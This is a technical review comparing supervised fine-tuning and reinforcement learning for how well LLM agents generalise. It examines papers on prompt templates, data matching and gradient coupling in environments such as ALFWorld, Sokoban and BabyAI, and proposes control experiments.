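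All four versions keep the JSON output. If the format changed too, the SFT model might fail nearly every task for that reason alone, leaving no gain to measure. A fifth version could rename the JSON fields and use a scoring program that accepts both the old and new names.

The records of each attempt would be as useful as the scores. Liu, Tan and colleagues ran their tests a second time, executing calls written in the wrong schema whenever the intended action was clear. This let them distinguish errors in choosing an action from errors in formatting it. In EB-ALFRED, testers could count how often a planner writes the right action name beside its old number, a mismatch like the one in Wu and colleagues' mug example.

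The main weakness is sample size. With four scores near 60% on 300 tasks each, the difference between the two gains must reach about 11 points to be significant, or 8 if the results are correlated at 0.5. Such a test could detect the complete loss of a 15-point gain but not the loss of a third of it. Testers could add tasks from the rest of ALFRED's validation set for familiar rooms. They should also write several versions of the new template, because a single version might happen to suit one of the two models.

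## Fixed and varied prompts in supervised and reinforcement training

Papers on EB-ALFRED planners often rely on the idea that reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised training. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence, comparing the two on a card game and a navigation task. Two later papers argue that supervised models do badly in such comparisons because of their training data. If so, when a planner sees one prompt template in SFT and another in RFT, its gain may come from the second template and not from reinforcement.

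### New rules for cards and directions

In the card game, General Points, the model gets four playing cards, as text or as an image, and has to write a formula that equals 24 and uses each card once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. At test time they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand contains at least one of them. In the navigation task, V-IRL, the model follows written directions past landmarks that are shown in street photographs or described in text. During training it turns by naming a compass direction, such as "northeast", and at test time it has to use "left", "right", "slightly left" or "slightly right". The prompt always states the current rule, so these tests change the template and action names but not the kind of task.

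Chu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some initial SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either more SFT or reinforcement learning (PPO), using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows percentage accuracy under the changed rule.

| Task | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Points, text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| General Points, images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
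| V-IRL, text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| V-IRL, images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |

The V-IRL figures count single steps. With images, neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes.

Reinforcement training improved performance in all four cases, while SFT reduced it each time. The model may still have known how to navigate when its score fell from 80.8% to 1.3%. A V-IRL attempt ends after two wrong answers, and the published example routes begin with a turn, so a model that knew where to go but kept answering "east" where the new rule required "left" would score close to zero.

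In the card game, reinforcement gained only 3 or 4 points, and this gain depended on letting the model see feedback on a wrong formula and try again. When Chu and colleagues allowed one try, reinforcement added 0.5 points under the new rule, and with ten tries it added 6. In the published example of the changed prompt, the task description has the new card values, but the output section still has the old ones. If the real test prompts had the same error, it may have lowered the scores of both methods.

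In another test, the images changed but the rules stayed the same. After training on black cards, accuracy on red cards rose from 23.6% to 41.2% with reinforcement and fell to 13.7% with SFT. On V-IRL routes from cities around the world, success rose from 16.7% to 77.8% with reinforcement and fell to 11.1% with SFT. The V-IRL test has only 18 routes, so successes rose from 3 to 14 with reinforcement and fell to 2 with SFT. The gain from reinforcement is far too large to be chance, but the loss of one route with SFT could be.

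To check whether the supervised data was the cause, Chu and colleagues repeated SFT on card-game attempts that included mistakes and feedback. Accuracy under the new rule still fell, and they conclude that SFT itself causes memorisation. However, these attempts varied the path to an answer but apparently not the value of the face cards, so the model still had no practice with a second rule.

Even in these experiments, reinforcement depended on SFT. Without any SFT, every card-game run failed because the base model produced rambling text instead of an answer that the program could score. Reinforcement also could not restore performance under the new rule if the model had been given far too much SFT.

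The comparison also depends on when SFT stops. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reproduces the advantage of reinforcement over the last SFT checkpoint, but reports that an earlier SFT checkpoint generally did at least as well under the changed conditions. On this account, reinforcement mostly restored performance that had been lost during later SFT. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that when SFT used long worked solutions, performance outside the training domain first fell and then recovered with further training. A single SFT checkpoint can therefore mislead if it is taken too early or too late.

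### The frozen-prompt hypothesis

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, blame the fixed prompt for SFT's poor generalisation. If every training prompt has the same action names, a model that looks them up in the prompt has the same training loss as one that ignores them, so SFT does not train the model to keep using that part of the prompt.

They tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on a text version of General Points and on Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. The Sokoban training data consisted of 3,981 expert moves on a 6 × 6 grid with one box. The actions were always called "up", "down", "left" and "right" in training, but at test time they renamed them in the prompt to 1–4, to A–D, or to the arbitrary symbols \*, &, 1 and M.

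After SFT on the bare answers, both models scored 0% with every set of new names. When Lin and colleagues kept a renamed prompt but had the scoring program accept the old names, Qwen scored 93% and Llama 90%, almost as high as with the original prompt. This is direct evidence that the models could still solve the puzzles but kept answering with the old names, such as "up". The failure would look like an inability to plan if one saw only the success rate.

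Their main remedy was to vary the prompt. For each Sokoban example, they drew four random words as action names and stated in the prompt what each one meant. In General Points, they varied the values of the face cards. They also tried training on worked reasoning instead of answers alone, with and without varied prompts. The next table gives Sokoban success rates in percent, first for Qwen and then for Llama. The second-to-last column is the average over the three sets of new names, and the last is the average over three harder kinds of puzzle, with a 10 × 10 grid, two boxes, or both.

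| Training | Original names | New names | Harder puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98 / 92 | 0 / 0 | 39 / 30 |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91 / 91 | 88 / 88 | 32 / 26 |
| SFT on reasoning | 100 / 99 | 58 / 32 | 46 / 47 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 100 / 99 | 98 / 96 | 57 / 52 |
| brief SFT, then reinforcement | 90 / 43 | 67 / 19 | 27 / 8 |

Varied prompts almost eliminated the problem with new names but did not help with harder puzzles, for which worked reasoning did help. The results for General Points are less favourable to the hypothesis. The columns show the values of the face cards, followed by two harder versions of the game.

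| Training | 10, as in training | 5 or 7 | 12, or 11 to 13 | Numbers from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 61 / 71 | 24 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 0 / 1 |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 78 / 82 | 71 / 68 | 8 / 8 | 3 / 4 | 1 / 0 |
| SFT on reasoning | 95 / 96 | 90 / 92 | 86 / 85 | 80 / 80 | 26 / 18 |
| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 96 / 97 | 93 / 93 | 90 / 90 | 84 / 82 | 29 / 23 |
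| brief SFT, then reinforcement | 93 / 92 | 84 / 85 | 81 / 74 | 69 / 65 | 22 / 37 |

On the exact rule that Chu and colleagues used, with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, varied prompts raised success only from 6% to 7% for Qwen and from 0% to 6% for Llama, although Lin and colleagues write that varied prompts resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported. That rule also requires arithmetic with numbers that did not appear in training, which the models learned to handle only from worked reasoning. With reasoning, the fixed prompt did little harm in this game, perhaps because a model that writes out its steps has to restate each card's value.

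The hypothesis also doesn't explain why Qwen did poorly when face cards were worth 5 or 7. Qwen's answers scored only 1% when the program graded them by the old rule, so Qwen wasn't still applying that rule.

The comparison with reinforcement is uneven. Lin and colleagues report no reinforcement run with varied prompts, so the fairest comparison for their reinforcement models is SFT on reasoning with a fixed prompt. Reinforcement did better than this baseline on renamed Sokoban actions with Qwen (67% against 58%) and worse almost everywhere else. Their Sokoban reward gives full credit only for the expert's move, so an equally good alternative gets almost none. ORBIT's offline reward has the same weakness. Llama solved only 43% of puzzles even with the original action names, which suggests that this run mostly failed to learn the game.

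To produce the worked reasoning, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on each game with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, then sampled 16 answers per prompt from the trained model and kept the correct ones. Their results show that supervised training can pass on much of what reinforcement produced, including its robustness, but not that reinforcement was unnecessary.

With a fixed prompt, reinforcement training generalised much better than SFT on bare answers, possibly because it changes the model less and so preserves its tendency to follow the prompt. Lin and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a penalty to SFT for moving the weights away from those of the original model. With the strongest penalty, Llama's average on renamed Sokoban actions rose from 0% to 59%, while its score with the original names fell from 92% to 77%. In General Points, the same penalty cut success under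 the training rule from 71% to 15%. Staying close to the original model does seem to preserve its tendency to follow the prompt, but the penalty reduces performance on the training tasks much more than varied prompts do.

Training on a fixed prompt isn't always harmful. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, trained Qwen3 models with one fixed instruction to judge whether a passage answers a query, then tested them on paraphrases of that instruction. The spread of scores between paraphrases shrank by 54–71% in the 1.7- and 4-billion-parameter models and didn't clearly change in the 8-billion-parameter model. Every paraphrase required the same two labels, "Relevant" or "Irrelevant", so a model could answer correctly without relying on the wording, whereas in Sokoban the new names changed which answer was correct.

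### Matching the amount of data

In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also questioned the usual assumption that a comparison of SFT and reinforcement is fair if both use the same prompts. GRPO typically samples several answers per prompt, eight in this case, while SFT gets one.

In one study, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested on five mathematics benchmarks and twelve in other areas, including science, planning and common sense. Reinforcement training raised the average score on the twelve non-mathematics benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with one correct answer per problem raised it to 34.9 when the answers came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and to 38.7 when they came from the reinforcement-trained model itself. SFT on a mixture of the two, with 30% of the answers from Qwen3-14B,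 raised it to 40.1.

Part of this gap probably reflects answer format. On MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options, guessing should score about 10%. The model trained on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1%, so it must usually have failed to give an answer that the scoring program could read. The pattern is the same on a related test, MMLU-Pro+. Without these two tests, reinforcement averages 44.7, SFT on the reinforcement-trained model's answers averages 43.2, and SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers averages 41.7. Reinforcement's lead over the two supervised models shrinks from 5.1 and 8.9 points to 1.5 and 3.0.

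Hou and colleagues then matched the supervised data to the reinforcement data in four ways:

| What they matched | Supervised examples |
|---|---|
| prompts | about 15,000 |
| prompts that reinforcement solved at least once | about 10,000 |
| correct answers | about 39,600 |
| all answers, including wrong ones | about 138,000 |

Matching the correct answers removed most of the gap between SFT and reinforcement training, and matching all answers removed the rest. SFT then averaged 43.7 with answers from the reinforcement-trained model. These included 98,600 wrong answers, but most of them contain sound intermediate steps. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong answers with correct ones barely changed the average (43.4).

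The best mixture, with 10% of the data from Qwen3-14B, averaged 44.4, which is 0.6 points above reinforcement. Hou and colleagues present this as better generalisation, but the standard error of the difference is also about 0.6, before counting any variation between training runs, so it is safer to treat the two as tied. With a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and reinforcement 42.5.

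Using the full set of answers instead of one per problem added 5.0 points when the answers came from the reinforcement-trained model, but only 1.8 points, to 36.7, when they came from Qwen3-14B. The successful supervised models therefore depended on reinforcement training to produce their data, as they did for Lin and colleagues.

More computation doesn't explain the benefit of more data. Hou and colleagues repeated a smaller set of answers until training took about as many steps as with the full set, and the models still did worse. They attribute the difference to rare solution methods. They had another model label the answers and found 132 methods in the data with eight answers per problem, compared with 101 in the data with one. But they counted only methods that occurred at least 100 times, so a larger dataset would look more varied almost automatically. A more informative experiment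 removed answers with rare methods from the training data. The resulting model gave 40 correct answers using such methods on MMLU-Pro, compared with 108 for a model trained on the usual data.

### The theorems and their one-step model

Hou and colleagues support the role of rare methods with a mathematical model of a very small network. The model has L questions, each solvable by K methods. Each prompt mixes cues for the methods with irrelevant tokens. The network's single attention layer must learn which tokens to attend to. The output layer is fixed and already links each cue to the right answer, as a stand-in for knowledge from pretraining.

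The supervised data for a question has one common method and many rare ones. Let p be the share of a particular method in that data. After a single training step from zero weights, both SFT and reinforcement put at most

ε = log(K) / K

of their probability on wrong answers to ordinary prompts. With K = 1,000 and natural logarithms, this is about 0.7%. Reinforcement spreads the rest almost evenly over the methods.

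At test time, each prompt contains the cue for only one method, so the network can't fall back on a different one. The error of the reinforcement-trained network is then of order 1/K³ for every method. For SFT it depends on the method's share in the training data:

- if p ≥ 1/log(K), the error is also of order 1/K³;
- if p ≤ 1/K, the network is right at most half the time.

For K = 1,000, the thresholds are about 14.5% and 0.1%. Shares must add up to 1, so at most six of the 1,000 methods can pass the upper threshold, and the theorem gives no result for methods between the two. The theorems don't depend on the size of the dataset, because they use average losses over the whole distribution. Sampling more answers from the same model makes a rare method more likely to turn up but doesn't change its expected share. The theorems therefore give more support to a balanced set of methods than to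 a large one.

The assumptions also favour reinforcement. It maximises the exact probability of a correct answer without sampling, so it can't miss a method by failing to try it, as a real planner often does. The theoretical model also has no prompt template or action names, so the theorems don't apply to the frozen-prompt hypothesis.

### Where the three papers agree

Chu and colleagues agree with Lin and colleagues that SFT on bare answers with one fixed rule can fail almost completely when the rule changes, while reinforcement with the same fixed rule mostly doesn't. The choice of algorithm therefore matters under those conditions, but they disagree about the cause. Chu and colleagues attribute the failure to SFT in general. This claim is too strong, since better data brought supervised models level with reinforcement-trained ones in both later papers.

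The later papers differ on which data matters, but their experiments also varied different things. Lin and colleagues changed the prompts and the reasoning without studying the number of answers per prompt, while Hou and colleagues kept the prompt the same and changed the number and source of the answers. Hou and colleagues' test also changed the subject of the questions, which calls for general reasoning more than attention to a renamed action. Each explanation could be right for its own kind of test.

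Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, add another factor, the difficulty of the training examples. GRPO in effect skips the easiest and hardest prompts, where all the sampled answers get the same reward, while SFT learns from every example. Using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is also ORBIT's base model, they compared accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of images. Ordinary SFT averaged 57.6% and GRPO 59.5%. SFT without the easy and hard examples reached 60.4%, and SFT without only the hard ones reached 61.1%. (They report 62.1%, but their four scores average 61.1%.) The tasks were naming and locating objects, so the evidence on planning is indirect.

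### A control for the EB-ALFRED planners

ORBIT's two stages differ in most of these respects at once. RFT used far more samples than SFT, trained on the model's own answers and filtered out the easiest and hardest prompts. It also introduced a new template and new action names, so the final model had practised with two kinds of action list, while the SFT model had seen only one. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that this difference alone could make a model read the list more carefully, as EB-Habitat requires.

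The size of this effect is hard to predict. ORBIT's supervised answers included reasoning, so it is closer to the models that kept 58% and 32% on renamed Sokoban actions than to those that fell to zero. Existing comparisons don't resolve the question, because ORBIT's second round of SFT would be a useful comparison only if it used the RFT prompts, and *RoboGPT-R1* changed the reinforcement data without a matching pair of supervised runs.

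A control that separates data from algorithm needs four runs from one SFT checkpoint, all on the same ALFRED demonstrations:

| Second stage | EB-ALFRED's template and action names | Several templates and sets of names |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT-fixed | SFT-varied |
| RFT | RFT-fixed | RFT-varied |

For the supervised runs, the developers should sample eight answers to each prompt from the checkpoint and use a program to keep those that would earn the full reward in RFT. Both methods would then train on the model's own answers, and the supervised runs would exclude prompts the model can't solve. The developers should also drop prompts the model always solves, which have no effect in RFT, and match the number of correct answers across the two methods. RFT would still differ in sampling new answers as the model improves, but resampling the supervised answers every few hundred steps would reduce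 this difference.

All four models should then be tested with a template and action names that none of them trained on. If SFT-varied and RFT-varied do equally well and both beat the fixed runs, prompt variety explains the gain. If RFT leads by the same amount with fixed and varied prompts, the algorithm explains it. If RFT leads only with fixed prompts, that would match what Lin and colleagues found for bare answers, where reinforcement partly made up for a fixed prompt.

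With 300 tasks and scores near 60%, one algorithm's average lead over the other must reach about 5.5 points to be statistically significant. To show that the lead differs between fixed and varied prompts, the difference must reach about 11 points. The true difference between the algorithms may well be smaller than either threshold. Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 53.2% on six reasoning tests after Lu and colleagues trained it on its own correct answers to school-level problems, and 53.1% after they trained it with GRPO.

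## Moving trained agents to other environments

Most of the EB-ALFRED planners gained far less on EB-Habitat than on EB-ALFRED. They had also been trained with SFT on ALFRED data, so it is hard to tell how well the gains from reinforcement learning alone carry over. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) better isolated the effect of reinforcement learning in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* They started from the general models Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, trained each with GRPO in one of five text environments, and tested it in all five.

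| Environment | What the agent does | Some of its actions | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | finds and buys a product that fits a request | search, click | 200 |
| SearchQA | answers questions with a search engine | search, answer | 400 |
| TextCraft | makes items from the game Minecraft | get, craft | 100 |
| ALFWorld | does household tasks | go to, take, heat, clean | 200 |
| BabyAI | finds and moves objects in a grid world | turn right, go to, pick up | 90 |

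Each score is an average over eight attempts per task.

### From easy tasks to hard ones

The first experiment used only one environment. Xi and colleagues split the tasks into easy and hard halves by how often the untrained 7B model completed them, and trained agents on only one half. The table gives the 7B model's scores on the hard test tasks.

| Environment | Untrained | Trained on easy tasks | Trained on hard tasks |
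|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 17.4 | 77.5 | 81.4 |
| SearchQA | 10.4 | 21.1 | 27.0 |
| TextCraft | 16.0 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| ALFWorld | 21.4 | 89.7 | 94.6 |
| BabyAI | 47.9 | 76.1 | 77.9 |

Training on easy tasks produced 64% to 94% of the gain from training on hard ones. Training on easy tasks and then hard ones often did slightly better still.

The gains are large, but the interface stayed the same, so some of them may come from better use of the environment's commands rather than better planning.

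### From one environment to another

The second experiment changed the environment. The next table shows how many points each agent gained or lost compared with the untrained model, first for the 3B model and then for the 7B model.

| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +73 / +58 | +2 / +2 | +4 / +7 | +10 / −2 | +9 / +12 |
| SearchQA | +8 / +18 | +18 / +15 | +8 / +2 | −1 / −10 | +4 / +13 |
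| TextCraft | −1 / +10 | −2 / +1 | +59 / +47 | −2 / +5 | +2 / +11 |
| ALFWorld | +7 / +6 | 0 / −2 | +10 / +3 | +79 / +65 | +3 / +6 |
| BabyAI | +13 / −18 | −1 / −2 | +2 / +6 | −9 / +2 | +25 / +22 |

The average gain was 51 points for the 3B model and 41 for the 7B model in the environment used for training, but 3.3 and 3.4 points in the other four. Of the 40 transfers to a new environment, 12 lowered the score, although many of the small changes in both directions could be due to chance. The March 2026 version of the paper calls this transfer "weaker", and the ICML version, *Does Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, calls it "unstable".

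After training in one of the four other environments, the 3B model's ALFWorld score fell by an average of 0.5 points and the 7B model's by 1.4 points. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to ALFWorld's strict rules, since it answers every invalid command with "Nothing happens" and doesn't explain what went wrong. If they are right, an agent could plan a household task well and still fail because it doesn't know the exact commands.

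The clearest positive case is transfer from SearchQA to WebShop. In a published example, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search box and got irrelevant products, while the agent trained on SearchQA searched for the key details and found the right product. A real skill seems to have carried over, but both environments have an action called "search", so the interface was also partly familiar.

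Similarity between environments is generally a poor guide to transfer. According to *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), training on the puzzle Sokoban helped more in a text world of science experiments than training on ALFWorld did, though ALFWorld is much more realistic. Transfer correlated best with the amount of information in each state and the complexity of the planning. In the same study, SFT before reinforcement helped prevent forgetting but weakened generalisation to domains missing from the SFT data. This is a concern for the EB-ALFRED planners, whose SFT data came mostly from ALFRED.

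### Training in sequence

In the third experiment, Xi and colleagues trained the 7B model in one environment and then in a second, for all 20 ordered pairs. The second round of training caused little forgetting. The model's score in the first environment usually dropped by less than 5 points, and the largest drop was 9 points, on TextCraft after training on SearchQA.

They also report that these agents matched or exceeded the score of an agent trained only in the second environment, but in their detailed results, an agent exceeded that score in only five of the 20 pairs. Most of the shortfalls were small, but an agent trained on ALFWorld and then BabyAI scored 13 points lower on BabyAI than one trained only on BabyAI.

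Training on all five environments in sequence worked about as well as training on a mixture of them. This suggests that a developer who knows where an agent will work can add that environment to its training. But training on a second environment can make an agent worse at a third. TextCraft training alone raised the ALFWorld score from 26.6% to 31.5%, but when training on WebShop, SearchQA or BabyAI followed, the score fell to between 18% and 23%. The order of training also mattered. An agent trained on BabyAI and then SearchQA scored 40.6% on TextCraft, while one trained in the opposite order scored 25.0%.

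### BabyAI's list of valid actions

The worst transfer was from BabyAI to WebShop, where the 7B model's score fell from 28.6% to 10.3%. Xi and colleagues attribute this to BabyAI's interface, which, unlike those of the other four environments, lists the valid actions in the prompt at every step. They argue that the agent comes to depend on this list during training and gets worse at reasoning over many steps, and that it then fails to produce valid actions in environments without a list.

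The drop is probably not due to chance, because the 7B model's WebShop score fell when BabyAI training followed training on TextCraft (from 38.3% to 23.0%), ALFWorld (from 34.3% to 25.7%) and SearchQA (from 47.1% to 44.4%). Only the agent that had already trained on WebShop kept its score.

The explanation that the agent came to depend on the list is less secure. The 3B model saw the same list in training, yet its WebShop score rose by 13 points. TextCraft has no list either, and BabyAI training raised both models' scores there. On ALFWorld, the 3B model lost 9 points and the 7B model gained 2. An agent that depended on the list should have struggled in most of these cases. Xi and colleagues also didn't check the explanation by training an agent on BabyAI without the list.

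Two Stanford students ran this check in 2026 as a course project. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on BabyAI with GRPO twice, once with the list at every turn and once with only a few fixed examples of how to write an action, and kept everything else the same. They tested both agents on BabyAI, with and without the list, and on ALFWorld.

| Model | BabyAI, with list | BabyAI, without list | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
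| untrained | 0.273 | 0.188 | 0.013 |
| trained with the list | 0.321 | 0.273 | 0.013 |
| trained without the list | 0.323 | 0.281 | 0.013 |

Training without the list did not improve transfer. When the students added a BabyAI-style list to the ALFWorld prompts, both trained agents still scored 0.013. They conclude that transfer was poor because the agent had learned to go to the nearest plausible object and act on it, a strategy that suits only BabyAI, and not because of the list. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to heat an apple and put it in the garbage can. It went to the fridge, found no apple, picked up a potato and got stuck trying to cool it. It also called the fridge "refrigerator 1", which is not a valid name in ALFWorld.

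The BabyAI scores are the more useful part of this project. Without the list of available actions, the score of the agent trained with it fell by 0.048 and the other agent's fell by 0.042, so the first agent was hardly more dependent on the list. However, BabyAI has a command for checking the available actions, so an agent may have been able to retrieve the missing list.

The ALFWorld scores are much weaker evidence. The untrained model's score of 0.013 is one game out of 80, so training could hardly lower it. Xi and colleagues measured 13.2% for the same untrained model and 4.5% after BabyAI training, so the students never reproduced the drop they set out to explain. Their training was also less effective, adding about 5 points on BabyAI compared with 25 for Xi and colleagues, and they trained each version only once. The project casts some doubt on the action-list account, but it doesn't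 justify the students' broader claim that redesigning the interface is unlikely to help. A better test would repeat the experiment with the 7B model and WebShop, where the drop was largest.

### Gradient coupling

In September 2025, another group of researchers proposed a cause they call gradient coupling, which arises in the training updates. A gradient is the direction in which an update moves the model's weights. In a game like ALFWorld, many situations look alike and lead to similar reasoning, so their gradients point in similar directions. An update that makes a good action more likely in one situation can therefore make a bad action more likely in another.

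In one example, the agent has to heat an egg and is standing in front of a closed fridge. The right action is to open the fridge, and the flawed one is to examine it. The reasoning behind each is nearly the same. If examining things has just been rewarded in a similar situation, the agent may start examining the fridge more often too.

GRPO would normally correct such a mistake, but the researchers show that the correction can be too weak. Suppose the agent chooses the flawed action with probability q, and the action adds r to its chance of failing. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, the average push on that action is

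push = −r q(1 − q) + δA′

The first term is GRPO's own correction. In the second term, A′ is the push on the corresponding action in a similar situation where that action is useful, and δ is the fraction of that push that carries over.

With made-up values of r = 0.2, A′ = 0.05 and δ = 0.3, the second term is 0.015. If the agent makes the mistake half the time, the correction is −0.05 and the total is −0.035, so the mistake becomes rarer. If it makes the mistake 95% of the time, the correction is only −0.0095 and the total is +0.0055, so the mistake becomes even more common. The total changes sign at about 92%. The correction is weak at such high rates because nearly all the sampled attempts contain the mistake, and GRPO has few attempts without it to compare them with.

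The remedy is to also train the agent to judge whether an action was good or bad, rewarding it for correct judgements. This requires the network to represent good and bad actions differently, which should reduce the unwanted carry-over. In a second version, another language model also condenses the judgements into written advice, which is added to the training prompts to make common mistakes rarer.

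The researchers tested this on ALFWorld by excluding two of the six task types, Cool & Place and Pick Two & Place, from training. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model and training | Training tasks | New tasks of the trained types | Held-out types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | 16.4 | 15.6 | 9.4 |
| 3B, GRPO | 82.7 | 69.4 | 39.7 |
| 3B, with judging | 85.9 | 75.9 | 44.7 |
| 3B, with judging and advice | 89.3 | 78.4 | 45.2 |
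| 7B, untrained | 34.8 | 33.6 | 20.7 |
| 7B, GRPO | 92.9 | 87.5 | 48.1 |
| 7B, with judging | 92.7 | 91.2 | 57.2 |
| 7B, with judging and advice | 93.2 | 90.4 | 61.5 |

The rows for ordinary GRPO give the best evidence about new instructions. GRPO added 54 points for both models on new tasks of the trained types, but only about half as much on the held-out types (30 points for the 3B model and 27 for the 7B model). The template and action names were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the tasks. Practice with the interface may still explain much of the gain on the held-out types.

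The held-out types are also somewhat harder, judging by the scores before training, but this explains only part of the gap. *Group-Reflective Self-Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained the same 7B model on all six types with GRPO. The model then completed 82% of the cooling tasks and 83% of the two-object tasks, though there were probably only about twenty of each.

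The remedy helped the 7B model most on the held-out types, where judging added 9 points and the advice another 4. In a separate set of runs with three reinforcement learning algorithms, judging added only 3 to 4 points on those types. Replacing GRPO with GiGPO, an algorithm that also assigns credit to individual steps, raised the score there much more, from 48.4% to 67.1%. On ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments, judging and advice together raised success on held-out types from 14.2% to 20.1% for the 3B model and from 27.7% to 33.5% for the 7B model.

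After training with the remedy, gradients for a good and a bad action were less similar than gradients for two good or two bad actions, as the theory predicts. But judging actions also gives the agents practice at recognising mistakes, which could raise scores without any change in coupling. The researchers reply that the agents' answers did not get longer or show more self-checking.

Gradient coupling could explain why an agent makes mistakes on unfamiliar tasks in a familiar game, but these tests don't show whether it also explains failures in a different environment. A fixed prompt template might make coupling worse, since most of the text is then the same in every situation. In their text-game experiments, Aissi and colleagues found that different states in one template had almost identical internal representations. The gradient coupling paper, however, attributes the similarity mainly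 to the words of the agent's reasoning and actions.

### One template for ALFWorld

The September 2025 paper and Zheng and colleagues' July 2026 paper use nearly the same ALFWorld prompt. Both versions begin "You are an expert agent operating in the ALFRED Embodied Environment", then list the task, the number of steps so far, the recent observations and actions, and the current observation in the same order. Both end with a list of the currently possible actions and the same tagged answer format as the *HiPER* template. The main difference is a paragraph of advice in the 2025 version.

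Training and testing both use this template. Zheng and colleagues gave every method the same software around the environment, and their agents saw the plain prompt at test time. In their own method, the agent compares its successful and failed attempts during training, but the resulting notes are used only to weight the updates. In the 2025 paper, the advice appears in the training prompts but not the test prompts. Agents trained with the advice still scored as well as most of the others or better, so they could at least work without that one paragraph.

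Zheng and colleagues report 83.6% on ALFWorld's unseen set, or 112 of 134 tasks, compared with 75.4% for GRPO. The rooms and particular tasks are new, but the six task types, twelve instruction patterns, action names and prompt template are the same as in training. The score is good evidence that the agent can search an unfamiliar room and carry out a familiar kind of task there. It doesn't measure how the agent would handle a new type of task, where the 2025 results suggest that success might fall by around half. It also doesn't test a different prompt or ordinary human wording, and agents can be sensitive to either even within one environment.

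The shared template makes comparisons between training methods fairer, because no method gets an easier prompt. But a method that wins because it fits this template best would look the same as one that teaches better planning.

The ALFWorld interface also differs between studies. Xi and colleagues used a version that doesn't list the possible actions at each step, and their 7B model reached 92.0% after GRPO. Zheng and colleagues' 7B model, also trained with GRPO, reached 88.3% with the list. An agent can therefore score high without the list, although the two studies also used different test tasks and training settings.

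Because both versions exist, researchers could train an agent in one and test it in the other, keeping the same household tasks but with the list added or removed. The agent should keep most of its score if it had learned to do the tasks, but lose much of it if it had learned to pick from the list. This would also test the explanation for BabyAI's poor transfer. Unlike the students' agents, the agents in this test would start with scores high enough for a drop to be measurable.
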